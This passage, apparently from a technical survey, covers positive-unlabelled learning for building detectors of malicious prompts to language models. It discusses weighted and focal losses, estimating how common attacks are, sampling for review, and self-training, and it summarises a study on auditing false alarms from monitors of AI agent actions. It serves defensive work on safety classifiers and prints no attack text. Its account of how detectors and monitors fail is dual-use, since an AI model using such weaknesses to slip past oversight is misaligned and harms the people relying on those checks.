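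Minimising the risk is also the wrong goal. If 0.1% of inputs are malicious, a detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a risk of 0.00005 from missed attacks and 0.001 from false alarms. Flagging nothing has a slightly lower total risk of 0.001, so minimising the risk would mean choosing no detector over this one.

### Giving rare attacks more weight

Because the estimator keeps the attack and benign parts separate, a developer can multiply the attack part by a weight w. At w = 20, a missed attack counts as much as 20 false alarms. Flagging nothing now has a risk of 0.020, while the detector above has 0.002. The best threshold for flagging an input drops from a 50% chance of being malicious to 1 in 21, or about 5%. Choosing w requires judging how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, and a system that sends flagged prompts to a second classifier can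 use a much larger weight than one that refuses them.

The weight also magnifies the uncertainty in the attack part of the risk estimate. If a detector flags 45 of 50 held-out positives, its measured recall is 90%, with a standard error of about 4 points. At w = 20, a 4-point error in recall changes the estimated risk by about 0.0008, nearly as much as all the false alarms contribute. Reducing this error requires more confirmed attacks, not more unlabelled traffic.

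Imbalanced nnPU, an earlier variant of the non-negative estimator for rare positives, assumes that oversampling the positives helps, which has the same effect as a larger w. If w made attacks and benign inputs count equally overall, training would minimize balanced error, which leads to many false alarms. In the comparison described below, this variant did hardly better than the ordinary non-negative estimator.

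### Focal loss for attacks that look benign

A uniform weight treats an obvious attack and a disguised one alike. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, instead give more weight to whichever examples the classifier currently gets wrong. They use focal loss, a modification of the logistic loss. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the logistic loss is −log p and the focal loss is

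−(1 − p)^γ · log p.

This γ is unrelated to the step size above. Zavitsanos and Paliouras set it to 3.

Suppose attacks are 0.1% of traffic and an untrained classifier gives every prompt a score of 0.01. With the logistic loss, each benign prompt has a loss of 0.01, so benign prompts contribute about 0.010 to the average loss. Attacks contribute only 0.001 × 4.6 = 0.0046, although the classifier misses all of them. Most of the loss therefore comes from prompts that the classifier already handles well. Focal loss multiplies each benign prompt's loss by 0.01³, which reduces the benign contribution to about 0.00000001 and leaves the attack contribution almost unchanged at 0.0045. Training then concentrates on the attacks and on any benign prompts that the classifier mistakes for them.

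Zavitsanos and Paliouras put this loss into the non-negative estimator and use the same batch procedure. They acknowledge that the result no longer estimates the true misclassification risk, and that its scores may be under- or over-confident. The loss also heavily penalizes high scores on hidden attacks, because training still treats them as benign. The subtraction cancels this penalty only if the confirmed positives are numerous and typical enough to estimate it well.

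They tested the method on 14 public data sets of measurements on subjects such as thyroid disease and seismic activity. Each data set had 540 to 5,000 rows, of which 1% to 14% were positives. They hid 25%, 50% or 75% of the positives among the negatives, once under SCAR and once under *selected at random* (SAR), where positives that resembled negatives were more likely to be hidden, much as reviewers are more likely to overlook disguised attacks. With 75% hidden, the data sets with the rarest positives had fewer than ten labelled positives for training.

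The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking's score is about equal to the share of positives, which averaged 6% here. The figures below are for tree-based classifiers. All except the random forest and Bekker and Davis's method use XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

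| Method | SCAR, 25% labelled | SCAR, 75% labelled | SAR, 25% labelled | SAR, 75% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool treated as negative | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Unbiased estimator | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Non-negative estimator | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Focused PU | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Random forest for rare positives (PUHRF) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Bekker and Davis's method for SAR | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
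| Every label correct, logistic loss | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The correction helped most when labels were scarcest. With a quarter of the positives labelled under SCAR, the non-negative estimator nearly doubled the naive classifier's score, and focal loss added another 9 points. In principle the naive classifier should rank inputs correctly under SCAR, so its poor score is probably due to trees with default settings overfitting the wrong labels. PUHRF, a random forest that chooses its splits by a measure less sensitive to class imbalance, tied with Focused PU or led it slightly in most settings. Focused PU was significantly better than all the other methods only when a quarter of the positives were labelled and the hidden ones were the hard ones.

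The small drop under SAR has been observed in experiments, but no theory guarantees it. Zavitsanos and Paliouras proved that under SAR the estimator's bias equals π times the covariance between an attack's relative chance of being confirmed and the difference between its loss as malicious and its loss as benign. If obvious attacks are confirmed more often, the confirmed sample makes the classifier look better than it is, and changing the loss function cannot remove that bias. They suggest that focal loss still helps because it emphasises the hard positives that biased labelling leaves out.

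Neural networks did badly on the same data. With a five-layer network and a quarter of the positives labelled under SCAR, the non-negative estimator had an AUROC of 0.54 and Focused PU 0.58, little better than chance. The datasets are small tables, on which decision trees usually do well, and nobody tuned the networks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a risk estimator will work with any model.

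Performance stayed fairly stable when Zavitsanos and Paliouras varied π from a quarter of its true value to four times it. The true value worked best, and large underestimates did the most harm. The stability may be partly because the area under the precision–recall curve depends only on how examples are ranked, not on a threshold.

**Misstated company accounts.** In their other test, labels were missing for a real reason. Regulators and auditors often take years to discover that a company misstated its accounts, so recent training data contain misstatements that nobody has found yet. The data covered 47,086 annual reports by US companies, about 1% of them misstated. For each test year from 2003 to 2014, the classifier trained on the three preceding years, and a misstatement counted as unlabelled if it was discovered after the test year. This hid about 40% of the misstatements in the training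 data.

The measure was R-precision. For a year with 30 misstatements, this is the share of the 30 highest-scoring reports that are true misstatements. The best earlier model, a neural network with focal loss that treated unlabelled reports as correct, reached 17.63%. The same network reached 19.10% with the PU correction. XGBoost with the correction reached 19.95%, and PUHRF reached 18.22%.

With about 30 misstatements a year, the gain from 17.63% to 19.95% means less than one extra misstatement found per year. About four in five of the reports at the top of the list were still false alarms. The network already used focal loss before the correction, so its small gain of 1.5 points is a cleaner measure of what the correction adds.

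### Tests on malicious content

Some published results in this area are worthless as evidence. *Learning Robust Representations for Malicious Content Detection* (Hossain, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.4% accuracy and near-perfect recall for a PU method. The data were 15,000 synthetic examples, each made up of ten numbers generated by a language model. The test set for the tuned logistic regression had 1,495 positive and 106 negative examples, and the classifier flagged all 1,601, so its accuracy is just the share of positives in the test set. The highest AUROC among the paper's classifiers was 0.73.

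*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more careful test. It studies monitors that read the record of an AI agent's actions and raise an alarm if something looks unsafe. In four combinations of monitor and data set, 39% to 58% of the alarms were false. Yan and colleagues wanted human reviewers to see the likely false alarms first, so they used safe runs, rather than malicious ones, as the confirmed examples. People had verified that these runs were safe, and none had raised an alarm. The unlabelled data were the runs that had raised alarms, and the task was to find the safe runs among them.

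In this setting SCAR fails by construction. Every confirmed safe run is one that the monitor accepted, and every hidden one is a safe run that it rejected. A classifier that learns from the confirmed runs in the ordinary way is likely to repeat the monitor's own mistakes. Yan and colleagues compensate for this in several steps:

1. They train a separate classifier to tell the confirmed safe runs from the alarms, and use its boundary to shift the safe runs' internal representations towards the alarms.
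2. They reduce the training penalty on alarms that look plausibly safe, so that the model is not pushed to rank them last.
3. They train several models, take the median position of each alarm in their rankings, and train a single model partly to reproduce that order.
4. They adjust the final order using similarities among the alarms and between the alarms and the safe runs.

The average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.644, compared with about 0.592 for the best of eight existing PU methods. About half of the alarms were false, so a random order would score between 0.39 and 0.58, depending on the monitor and data set. Reviewers who looked at only the first 5% of the queue would have found a third more false alarms than with the best existing method, but 5% of the 510 alarms is about 25, so the gain is a handful of cases.

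## How can the share of malicious inputs be estimated?

Computing the corrected risk requires a value for the prevalence π, as does converting a detector's scores into probabilities. A developer with 100 confirmed attacks and a million unread prompts does not know π, and a reasonable guess can be wrong by a factor of ten.

A detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 0.195% of traffic when 0.1% of that traffic is malicious. The developer can measure the flagged share on the unlabelled pool and recall on held-out confirmed attacks, but every other figure, including the false positive rate, depends on the assumed malicious share, π.

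| Assumed π | Estimated false positive rate | Estimated precision | Estimated risk of the detector | Estimated risk of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.147% | 24% | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% (true value) | 0.1% | 49% | 0.00105 | 0.001 |
| 0.2% | 0.005% | 97% | 0.00015 | 0.002 |

With the true share of malicious inputs, π, the detector is about as good as flagging nothing. It looks three times worse if π is set to half its true value, and 13 times better if π is set to double.

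Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data*, derived the error in the second column. If π̂ is the assumed value, then

estimated false positive rate − true rate = (π − π̂)/(1 − π̂) · (recall − true rate).

The error is larger for better detectors, because they catch more of the attacks that the developer has miscounted. It also affects the choice of threshold. A developer who assumes that 0.2% of inputs are malicious and wants a false positive rate of 0.1% will loosen the threshold until the true false positive rate is nearly 0.2%.

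Errors in the estimate of π affect the ranking of inputs much less. Kumagai and colleagues ran a standard estimator on eight data sets in which 20% of the pool was positive, and its estimates ranged from 9.6% to 38.2%. They then trained their own method with these estimates and measured its average recall over false positive rates up to 20%. This recall was at most 0.017 lower than when they trained with the true value. The non-negative risk estimator was far less stable, with recall falling from 0.543 to 0.198 on one data set. A ranking method that does not use π came within 0.04 of their method on every data set.

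### Why the data do not settle the question

A small number of confirmed attacks can mean that attacks are rare or that reviewers checked few inputs, and this ambiguity remains even if reviewers confirm attacks at random. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg et al., 2021) explains why. Suppose a pool of one million inputs contains 1,000 attacks, so the malicious share, π, is 0.1%. If we call a random half of those attacks benign, π falls to 0.05%, but the pool and the confirmed attacks stay the same. The "benign" inputs now include 500 that look just like attacks, and we cannot rule this out from the data because nobody has labelled any input as benign.

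The data do give an upper limit. Suppose 20% of the confirmed attacks are requests framed as fiction, and such requests make up 0.4% of the pool. If the confirmed attacks are typical, attacks framed as fiction make up 0.2 × π of the traffic. That cannot exceed 0.4%, so π is at most 2%. Now suppose that 10% of the confirmed attacks hide the request in an unusual encoding, which appears in only 0.012% of the pool. That lowers the limit to 0.12%. For any kind of input,

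(share of the pool) / (share of attacks) = π + (1 − π) · (share of benign inputs) / (share of attacks).

The last term is the error that benign inputs of that kind cause. The lowest ratio over all kinds is the best available upper limit on π. It equals π only if some kind of input is purely malicious, or if some kinds come arbitrarily close to being purely malicious.

### Assumptions that make π identifiable

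Bekker and Davis list four assumptions, from strongest to weakest. Each one implies those below it.

1. Attacks and benign inputs never overlap. Elkan and Noto's estimate of c, the average score of held-out positives, depends on this. If some attacks resemble benign prompts, their scores pull the average below c, and the estimate of π comes out too high.
2. Some combination of feature values, known as an anchor set, occurs only in attacks. Within it, the labelled share of the inputs equals c. An estimator called TIcE looks for such a region by growing a decision tree.
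3. Some function of the input, such as a classifier's score, isolates a region that contains only attacks. The region no longer has to correspond to particular feature values.
4. The benign distribution is irreducible with respect to the attack distribution, meaning that no share of the benign inputs is distributed exactly like attacks.

Irreducibility can hold even if no kind of input is exclusive to attackers. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different averages, where the attack curve is at least as wide as the benign one. Towards one end of the scale, benign inputs become increasingly rare relative to attacks but never disappear. An estimator would have to rely on examples from that end, where there are few of either class.

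For chat traffic even irreducibility is doubtful. A security team that tests a service with published jailbreaks sends the same text as an attacker. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, show that standard estimators then converge on

π + (1 − π) · (share of benign inputs distributed like attacks).

Suppose 0.1% of inputs are malicious and 0.1% of benign inputs are tests that mirror real attacks. Even with unlimited data, an estimator would give a malicious share of about 0.2%, double the true value. In general, the estimate equals the true share, π, divided by the highest probability of being malicious that any kind of input reaches. In this example that probability is about one half, because prompts that look like attacks are malicious only half the time.

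Developers generally cannot check the irreducibility assumption from the unlabelled pool. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that irreducibility is a property of the benign inputs in the pool, which nobody observes separately.

Zhu and colleagues offer a correction for developers who can put an upper limit on the chance that a prompt in some region of the inputs is malicious. If the limit is 50%, the developer randomly discards half of the pool's prompts in that region, runs any standard estimator, and multiplies the result by the share of the pool that remains. If the limit is set too high, the correction is incomplete but does no harm. In simulated radiation measurements, where the background covers the same energies as the source, the correction cut one estimator's average error from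 4.5 percentage points to 1.3. The true shares in these simulations ranged from 10% to 75%.

### The best-bin estimator

Garg and colleagues' method applies the upper limit to a classifier's scores instead of to kinds of prompt. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses this method to estimate prevalence.

1. Train a classifier to separate confirmed positives from the pool, and hold some of both back.
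2. Score the held-out examples.
3. For each possible threshold, find the share of held-out pool inputs above it and the share of held-out positives above it.
4. Divide the first share by the second. The result is π plus an error from any benign inputs above the threshold.
5. Choose the threshold at which this ratio plus a margin for sampling error is smallest, and report the ratio there.

The estimate approaches π, the share of malicious inputs, as the data grow, if a fair fraction of malicious inputs and no benign ones score above some threshold.

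Here is how it might go with 500 held-out attacks and 100,000 held-out pool prompts, 0.1% of them malicious.

| Attacks above the threshold | Pool prompts above the threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 475 (95%) | 195 | 0.205% |
| 300 (60%) | 66 | 0.11% |
| 10 (2%) | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows why the margin is necessary. The pool should have about two attacks above that threshold, but about one time in seven it will have none, and taking the lowest ratio would then give an estimate of zero prevalence.

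The margin also causes errors when attacks are rare. Garg and colleagues use a worst-case bound, which at 90% confidence is about 7 percentage points in the first row and 11 in the second. Both are much larger than the difference between the ratios, so the method selects the first row and gives an estimate of 0.205%, about twice the true value. The second row's estimate is nearly right, and its ordinary sampling error is only about an eighth of the estimate.

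Garg and colleagues report errors for pools that were half positive. On film reviews, the best-bin estimate was off by 1.1 points and Elkan and Noto's by 12. On small photographs, the best-bin estimate was off by 3.7 to 17.7 points, depending on the network. The part of the error caused by benign inputs does not shrink as attacks become rarer, and one point is ten times the prevalence in the chat example.

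These methods also estimate the malicious share of the pool, so a developer who has removed confirmed attacks needs to add them back to the count to get π. Wang and colleagues showed that using the pool's share as π biases the corrected risk in proportion to the difference between the two. If reviewers have removed half of the 1,000 attacks, the estimated risk of the detector above is about 0.0005 too low, an error nearly half the size of its true risk.

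### Estimators at low prevalence

Few researchers have tested estimators on rare positives. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) tested shares as low as 1%. Its estimator for randomly labelled positives, PULSCAR, finds the largest multiple of the confirmed positives' score distribution that fits under the score distribution of the unlabelled pool. In one illustration with a true share of 10%, it estimated 10.68%.

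The main synthetic tests used 2,000 labelled positives and 6,000 unlabelled examples, with classes that were deliberately hard to separate. When the true share of positives was 1%, PULSCAR's estimate was close, but the earlier methods TIcE, DEDPUL and KM2 all overestimated it. On the real data sets, DEDPUL estimated 2% or more whenever the true share was 1%. PULSCAR's estimates were nearly always somewhat high, and their relative error grew as the true share fell.

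Speed also matters, because a pool must be large to contain many rare attacks. According to *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, with 5,000 positives and 100,000 unlabelled examples, TIcE took almost 12 hours, DEDPUL 2 hours 40 minutes and PULSCAR about 3 minutes, while the KM software crashed.

These estimates tend to be too high, so they can serve as upper limits, but only if the confirmed attacks are typical. If those attacks include a family of jailbreaks that nobody uses on the service, the ratio for that family is zero, and so is the estimate of π.

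### Labelling a random sample

A developer can avoid all of these assumptions by having people read a random sample of the traffic. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, a sample of 3,000 contains about three, and reading it takes 50 hours at a minute per prompt. Finding three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 0.29%, a fourteenfold range. About one time in twenty, the sample would contain no attacks, and the developer could conclude only that the prevalence is probably below 0.1%.

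The relative precision of the estimate depends on the number of attacks found. Getting within about 20% of the true value takes roughly 100 attacks. At one attack per 1,000 prompts, that means reviewing 100,000 prompts, which takes about 1,700 hours.

Reviewers' mistakes also limit the accuracy of the estimate. If they wrongly mark one benign prompt in a thousand as malicious, the 3,000 prompts yield three false attacks on top of the three real ones, which doubles the estimate. Reading more prompts doesn't correct this error, so it is worth checking every prompt marked as an attack a second time.

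### Reading more of the high-scoring inputs

Most of the 3,000 prompts add very little to the estimate, because a detector would have scored them as plainly harmless. Sampling suspicious prompts heavily and then correcting for the oversampling is more efficient. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system for online posts. A risk score affects an item's chance of selection but is never used as its label. A language model labels the selected items, and people keep checking its labels because its behaviour can drift as the model, the content or the policy changes. Meta has released open-source software, ml_sampler, for the sampling step.

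The correction counts each selected item as the number of items it represents. Suppose the detector flags 1,949 of a million prompts, and 950 of those are attacks. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged prompts and 2,000 of the other 998,051. Each flagged prompt they read then counts as about two prompts, and each unflagged one as about 499.

The flagged sample contains about 487 attacks, so the estimated total among flagged prompts is 950, give or take about 40. The other 50 attacks are scattered through the rest of the traffic, and a sample of 2,000 prompts from it will usually include none of them. About one time in ten the sample includes one, which adds 499 to the estimated total. The estimate is still correct on average over many such samples. The standard error of the estimated share is about 0.016 percentage points, compared with 0.058 for 3,000 prompts chosen at random.

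Most of that gain is at the lower end of the range, since the prevalence is now almost certainly above 0.09%. The upper end hardly moves, because finding no attacks in 2,000 unflagged prompts still allows for up to 0.15% of that traffic to be malicious, so the total could be as high as 0.24%. Raising the chance of selection gradually with the score helps, because missed attacks often score just below the threshold. If the score predicts attacks poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as every prompt has some chance of selection.

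### When to trust an estimate from unlabelled data

An estimator is a reasonable choice when malicious inputs make up at least several percent of the pool, some of them are unmistakable, and the confirmed examples come from the same population as the hidden ones. Raw chat traffic usually fails the first condition and may fail the others. For such traffic, an estimator mainly provides a rough upper limit on the malicious share, which is most useful when privacy rules prevent anyone from reading a sample.

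If people can read even some of the flagged prompts, a simple calculation does better than any of the estimators:

π = precision × (share of traffic flagged) / recall.

In the example, reading 1,000 flagged prompts gives a precision of 48.7%, the detector flags 0.195% of traffic, and held-out confirmed attacks give a recall of 95%. Multiplying the precision by the flag rate and dividing by the recall gives an estimated malicious share of 0.1%, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of that value. This method works even if no kind of input is purely malicious.

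The recall figure is the weakest part of this estimate. If the detector catches 95% of the confirmed attacks but only half of the hidden ones, it would flag about 0.15% of traffic with a precision of 33%, and the calculation would give a prevalence of 0.05%, half the true value. Reading more flagged prompts would not expose the error. Reading the 2,000 unflagged prompts might, since a sample of that size would contain one attack on average, but about a third of such samples would contain none.

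## Can a classifier label its own training data?

A developer who is short of confirmed attacks can try to get more labels from the classifier itself. The procedure is a loop, known as bootstrapping or self-training:

1. Train a classifier on the examples that have labels.
2. Score the unlabelled pool.
3. Accept the most confident predictions as labels. These are called pseudo-labels.
4. Add them to the training data, retrain, and repeat until some stopping rule ends the loop.

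Self-training labels individual prompts in the unlabelled pool, whereas a corrected risk estimator only estimates how much the attacks in the pool add to the loss on average. Self-training works with any classifier and often needs no estimate of the prevalence π, but each wrong label becomes training data for the next round.

The loop cannot start without benign labels, so the older methods of positive-unlabelled learning work in two steps. They first pick out inputs from the pool that are almost certainly benign, called "reliable negatives", and then train on these and the confirmed positives. According to the survey by Bekker and Davis, this assumes separability, meaning that some classifier could tell the classes apart perfectly, and smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar chances of being positive. If both hold, the hidden attacks resemble the confirmed ones, and inputs that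 look very different are benign.

### Spies in the pool

The difficulty is deciding how different an unlabelled example must be from the known positives to count as negative. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002) address this in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents* by hiding some known positives in the unlabelled pool and checking how they score.

1. Pick 10% of the confirmed positives at random and move them into the pool. These are the spies.
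2. Train a classifier to separate the remaining positives from the pool, with everything in the pool, spies included, labelled benign.
3. Read off the spies' scores. The hidden attacks went through training under the same wrong label, so they should score like the spies.
4. Accept as benign every pool input that scores below all the spies, and leave the rest unlabelled.
5. Return the spies to the confirmed positives and train the final classifier.

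If the confirmed attacks are a random sample of all attacks, spies and hidden attacks are interchangeable, so a given hidden attack has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring below all n spies. With 100 confirmed attacks and ten spies, about 82 of the 900 hidden attacks end up among the reliable negatives. If most of the pool falls below the cut-off, about 0.008% of the reliable negatives are malicious, compared with 0.09% of the raw pool.

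That is an average, and the result varies a great deal when there are few spies. With ten spies, more than a fifth of the hidden attacks score below the cut-off about one time in ten. With ten confirmed attacks there is only one spy, and on average half of the hidden attacks score below the cut-off. A developer with so few confirmed attacks might do better with methods that need no confirmed positives.

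Having many spies causes the opposite problem. A single unusual spy, perhaps a mislabelled one, can score lower than most benign inputs, so hardly anything in the pool falls below the cut-off. Liu, Lee and colleagues therefore let a fixed share of the spies fall below it, and found that the exact share made little difference. But if 10% of the spies fall below the cut-off, about 10% of the hidden attacks do too, and these are the attacks that look most benign.

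The second step can correct some of these errors. Liu, Lee and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, which works from word counts, with expectation maximisation (EM). EM alternates between estimating each document's probability of being positive and refitting the classifier to those estimates. The confirmed positives keep their label throughout, but a "reliable" negative can be reclassified as positive.

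More rounds of EM often made the classifier worse. To decide when to stop, Liu, Lee and colleagues estimated the error rate after each round from the share of positives missed and the share of the pool flagged, the same two quantities as in the simplified risk formula of du Plessis and colleagues. In place of π, they used the share of the pool that the classifier was currently flagging. They stopped the first time the estimate rose.

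On 30 text collections in which about 18% of the pool was positive, the spy method had an average F score of 0.77, against 0.44 for naive Bayes with the whole pool labelled negative. When about 5% was positive, the scores were 0.74 and 0.72, so the spies barely helped. The first setting had two hidden positives for every labelled one, while the second had five labelled positives for every hidden one. It is hard to say what these results mean for chat traffic, because the tests did not cover the chat example's combination of a tiny share of positives and nine hidden attacks for each confirmed one.

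Liu and colleagues' 2003 comparison, which introduced the biased support vector machine (SVM), also tested spies in a harder setting, where 19 newsgroups together formed the negative class. The F scores below are averages over the 20 groups.

| Share of positives labelled | Spies, then one SVM | Spies, then repeated SVMs | Naive Bayes, pool as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.33 |
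| 30% | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The first row used about 70 labelled posts per group, which yields about ten spies. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to the small number of spies. The SVM probably contributed too, because picking the negatives with naive Bayes and no spies, then training one SVM, scored only 0.02. With few labels, the method that skipped both steps did best of the three.

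### Repeating the step, and when to stop

The third column of the table shows the simplest form of the loop. An SVM is trained on the positives and the reliable negatives, then classifies the rest of the pool. The examples it classifies as negative are added to the reliable negatives, and a new SVM is trained on the larger set. The loop ends when a round adds no new negatives.

Yu, Zhai and Han (2003), in *Text Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Documents*, worked out where such a loop stops. An SVM puts its boundary halfway between the positives and the nearest negatives. Suppose the nearest accepted benign prompt is 8 units from the confirmed attacks on some scale of similarity. The boundary goes at 4, and every pool prompt between 4 and 8 is labelled benign. If the nearest of those is at 4.2, the next boundary goes at 2.1. The boundary keeps moving toward the attacks until it reaches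 a gap with no prompts in it that is at least as wide as the distance from the gap's near edge to the attacks. For example, a gap from 2 to 4 would stop the loop, but a gap from 3 to 4 would be too narrow.

With few confirmed attacks, large parts of the malicious region are far from any of them, so the loop works only if a very wide gap separates malicious from benign examples. Without one, it labels the attacks hidden in the unlabelled data as benign and ends with a boundary drawn tightly around the confirmed examples, which Yu and colleagues call over-iteration. Chat traffic may not have such a gap, since harmless questions about hacking or poisons are worded much like harmful ones.

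The loop can collapse suddenly as the number of labelled positives falls. In finding news stories about company earnings, Yu and colleagues got an F score of 0.96 with 1,420 labelled positives but only 0.28 with 889. Naive Bayes, trained with the unlabelled pool treated as negative, scored 0.77 with the same 889 positives. They also examined a run with too few positives round by round. It took 30 rounds to finish but performed best in the fifth, which they could tell only because they had the true labels.

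Several stopping rules are designed to work without true labels. One tests the last SVM on the confirmed positives and, if it rejects more than 8% of them, goes back to the first SVM. Bekker and Davis describe a variant that stops the loop once the rejected share passes 5%, and another method that keeps every round's classifier and takes a weighted vote. The rejection rules detect when an SVM's boundary has moved into the confirmed positives, but they miss over-iteration because a boundary drawn tightly around those positives still accepts all of them. Testing on positives held out of training would reveal over-iteration, if the developer can spare any.

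Newer systems train a neural network in a similar loop. In *When Less is Enough*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for security flaws in source code, where labels for flawed code are more trustworthy than labels for sound code. They compared each unlabelled function with the flawed functions most similar to it, and took the unlabelled functions furthest from these as reliable negatives. They then fine-tuned a model in repeated rounds, adding its confident predictions of both flawed and sound code to the training data. Each round had less weight than the one before, so four rounds would have weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

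The method had higher F scores than four earlier methods on all three data sets, and manual checks of cases where the model disagreed with the labels found 23 wrong labels in one data set. But training stopped when accuracy on a validation set no longer rose, and measuring accuracy requires labelled examples of both classes.

### Agreement as evidence

A classifier's confidence in its own prediction is weak evidence that the prediction is correct, because both come from the same training, which may be flawed. Several methods therefore use a second source of evidence.

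Co-training, introduced by Blum and Mitchell in 1998, trains two classifiers on different information about the same examples. For web pages, one classifier uses the words on the page and the other uses the text of links pointing to it. Each classifier's confident predictions become training labels for the other. With only 12 labelled pages, co-training classified 788 pages as course home pages or other pages with 95% accuracy. It works when the two classifiers make different mistakes, and later experiments found that it can reduce accuracy when their predictions are strongly dependent. In a safety system, one classifier might use the prompt and the other the main model's reply, although an attack that disguises the request often disguises the reply too.

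**Consistency under paraphrase.** FixMatch, a widely used method, trains a model to give the same label to lightly and heavily altered versions of a prompt. If the model's confidence on the lightly altered version passes a threshold, say 0.95, its prediction becomes a pseudo-label, and the model trains to give that label to the heavily altered version. For example, if the lightly altered version scores 0.97 as malicious and a paraphrase scores 0.60, training pushes the paraphrase's score up. Prompts below the threshold contribute nothing in that round. The total loss is the loss on the labelled examples plus a weight times the pseudo-label loss on the unlabelled pool.

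Two refinements use stricter rules for accepting pseudo-labels. MarginMatch also requires the model to have favoured the same label, on average, over earlier rounds of training. MultiMatch gives the network three outputs and trains each one on pseudo-labels from the other two.

**Trends during training.** *Beyond Myopia*, by Wang and colleagues, labels inputs directly from the history of their scores. In their training runs, the scores of benign inputs fell steadily, unlike those of hidden positives. The method records each unlabelled input's score after every pass through the data, then averages the changes between all pairs of passes, with large jumps damped, to get one trend score per input. A standard procedure for finding a natural break in a list of numbers splits the inputs into two groups, and the group with the higher trend scores is labelled positive. An ordinary classifier then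 trains on these labels.

On credit-card fraud data with 100 labelled positives and a 5% prevalence, this method found 98.9% of the hidden frauds in the training pool, against 62.5% for the non-negative risk estimator. It needs neither the class prior π nor a confidence threshold, but the hidden positives must form a visible group. In a million prompts with 900 hidden attacks, if only 0.2% of the benign prompts had rising scores, those 2,000 prompts would outnumber the attacks by more than two to one.

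### A test on prompts to language models

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) tested FixMatch, MarginMatch and MultiMatch for detecting harmful prompts in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*. They started with about 77,000 training prompts from WildGuard, a public data set focused on adversarial requests. They kept the labels of 200 or 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and treated the rest as unlabelled. The classifier was a fairly small language model with about 180 million parameters.

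The method used to make the altered copies affected the results a good deal. The usual method is back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back. Dinută and colleagues found that this left prompts nearly unchanged or, with Russian, sometimes changed the subject. They instead had two uncensored language models replace the words that carried the harmful meaning with others that kept the intent, and lightly reword the rest. With 200 labels on a second data set, Aegis 2.0, MultiMatch scored 0.571 with back-translation and 0.672 with the rewritten prompts. A classifier trained without the unlabelled pool scored 0.642.

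The table gives the F scores on harmful prompts for MultiMatch with the rewritten prompts, averaged over three random choices of the labelled set.

| Training data | WildGuard | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| 200 labels and the pool | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 |
| 2,000 labels | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| 2,000 labels and the pool | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |
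| All 77,000 labels | 0.870 | – | – |

On WildGuard itself, the pool of unlabelled prompts closed two-thirds of the performance gap between training on 2,000 labels and training on 77,000. At the low end, though, adding 1,800 labels helped more than adding all the unlabelled prompts (0.828 against 0.795).

The drop in scores on the OpenAI moderation set is the more worrying result. With 2,000 labels, all six combinations of method and rewording did worse there than the classifier trained without the pool, scoring between 0.579 and 0.630. Dinută and colleagues suggest that their small model generalises poorly and that the pool was not diverse enough, since it came from the same source as the labelled prompts. The loop may also have fitted the classifier more closely to what WildGuard's makers count as harmful, and the OpenAI set may define harm differently.

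The study's labelled sets were balanced, so they included 100 or 1,000 verified benign prompts, and its pool was a curated collection full of attacks. A developer of a safety classifier has neither advantage, and live traffic differs enough from the study's data to change how the loop behaves.

### How errors feed on themselves

In a pool of a million prompts, of which 0.1% are attacks, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 999 benign prompts. If all 1,899 flagged prompts become pseudo-positives, only 47% of them are malicious.

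The 999 wrong labels are also concentrated among the benign prompts that look most like attacks, such as homework questions about computer security. Suppose the traffic contains 5,000 such questions. After retraining on 999 of them labelled as attacks, the classifier may well flag all 5,000. If its recall on real attacks stays at 90%, its precision drops to 15% (900 of 5,900 flagged prompts), and the classifier then trains on those labels in the next round.

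The harm from missed attacks is harder to notice. The 998,101 prompts that the classifier did not flag become pseudo-negatives. Only 100 of them are malicious, so 99.99% of the benign labels are correct. But if those 100 attacks all use one new technique, the next classifier trains on 100 examples of it labelled benign and none labelled malicious.

A high confidence threshold helps less than one would expect, because a classifier's confidence depends on the proportion of attacks in its training data. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, a score of 0.95 means the odds that a prompt is malicious are 19 to 1, assuming half of all prompts are malicious. In traffic with one attack per 999 benign prompts, the same score means odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 1.9%. To be 90% sure in that traffic, the developer would need a threshold of about 0.9999,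 and few classifiers are calibrated well enough for such an extreme score to be reliable.

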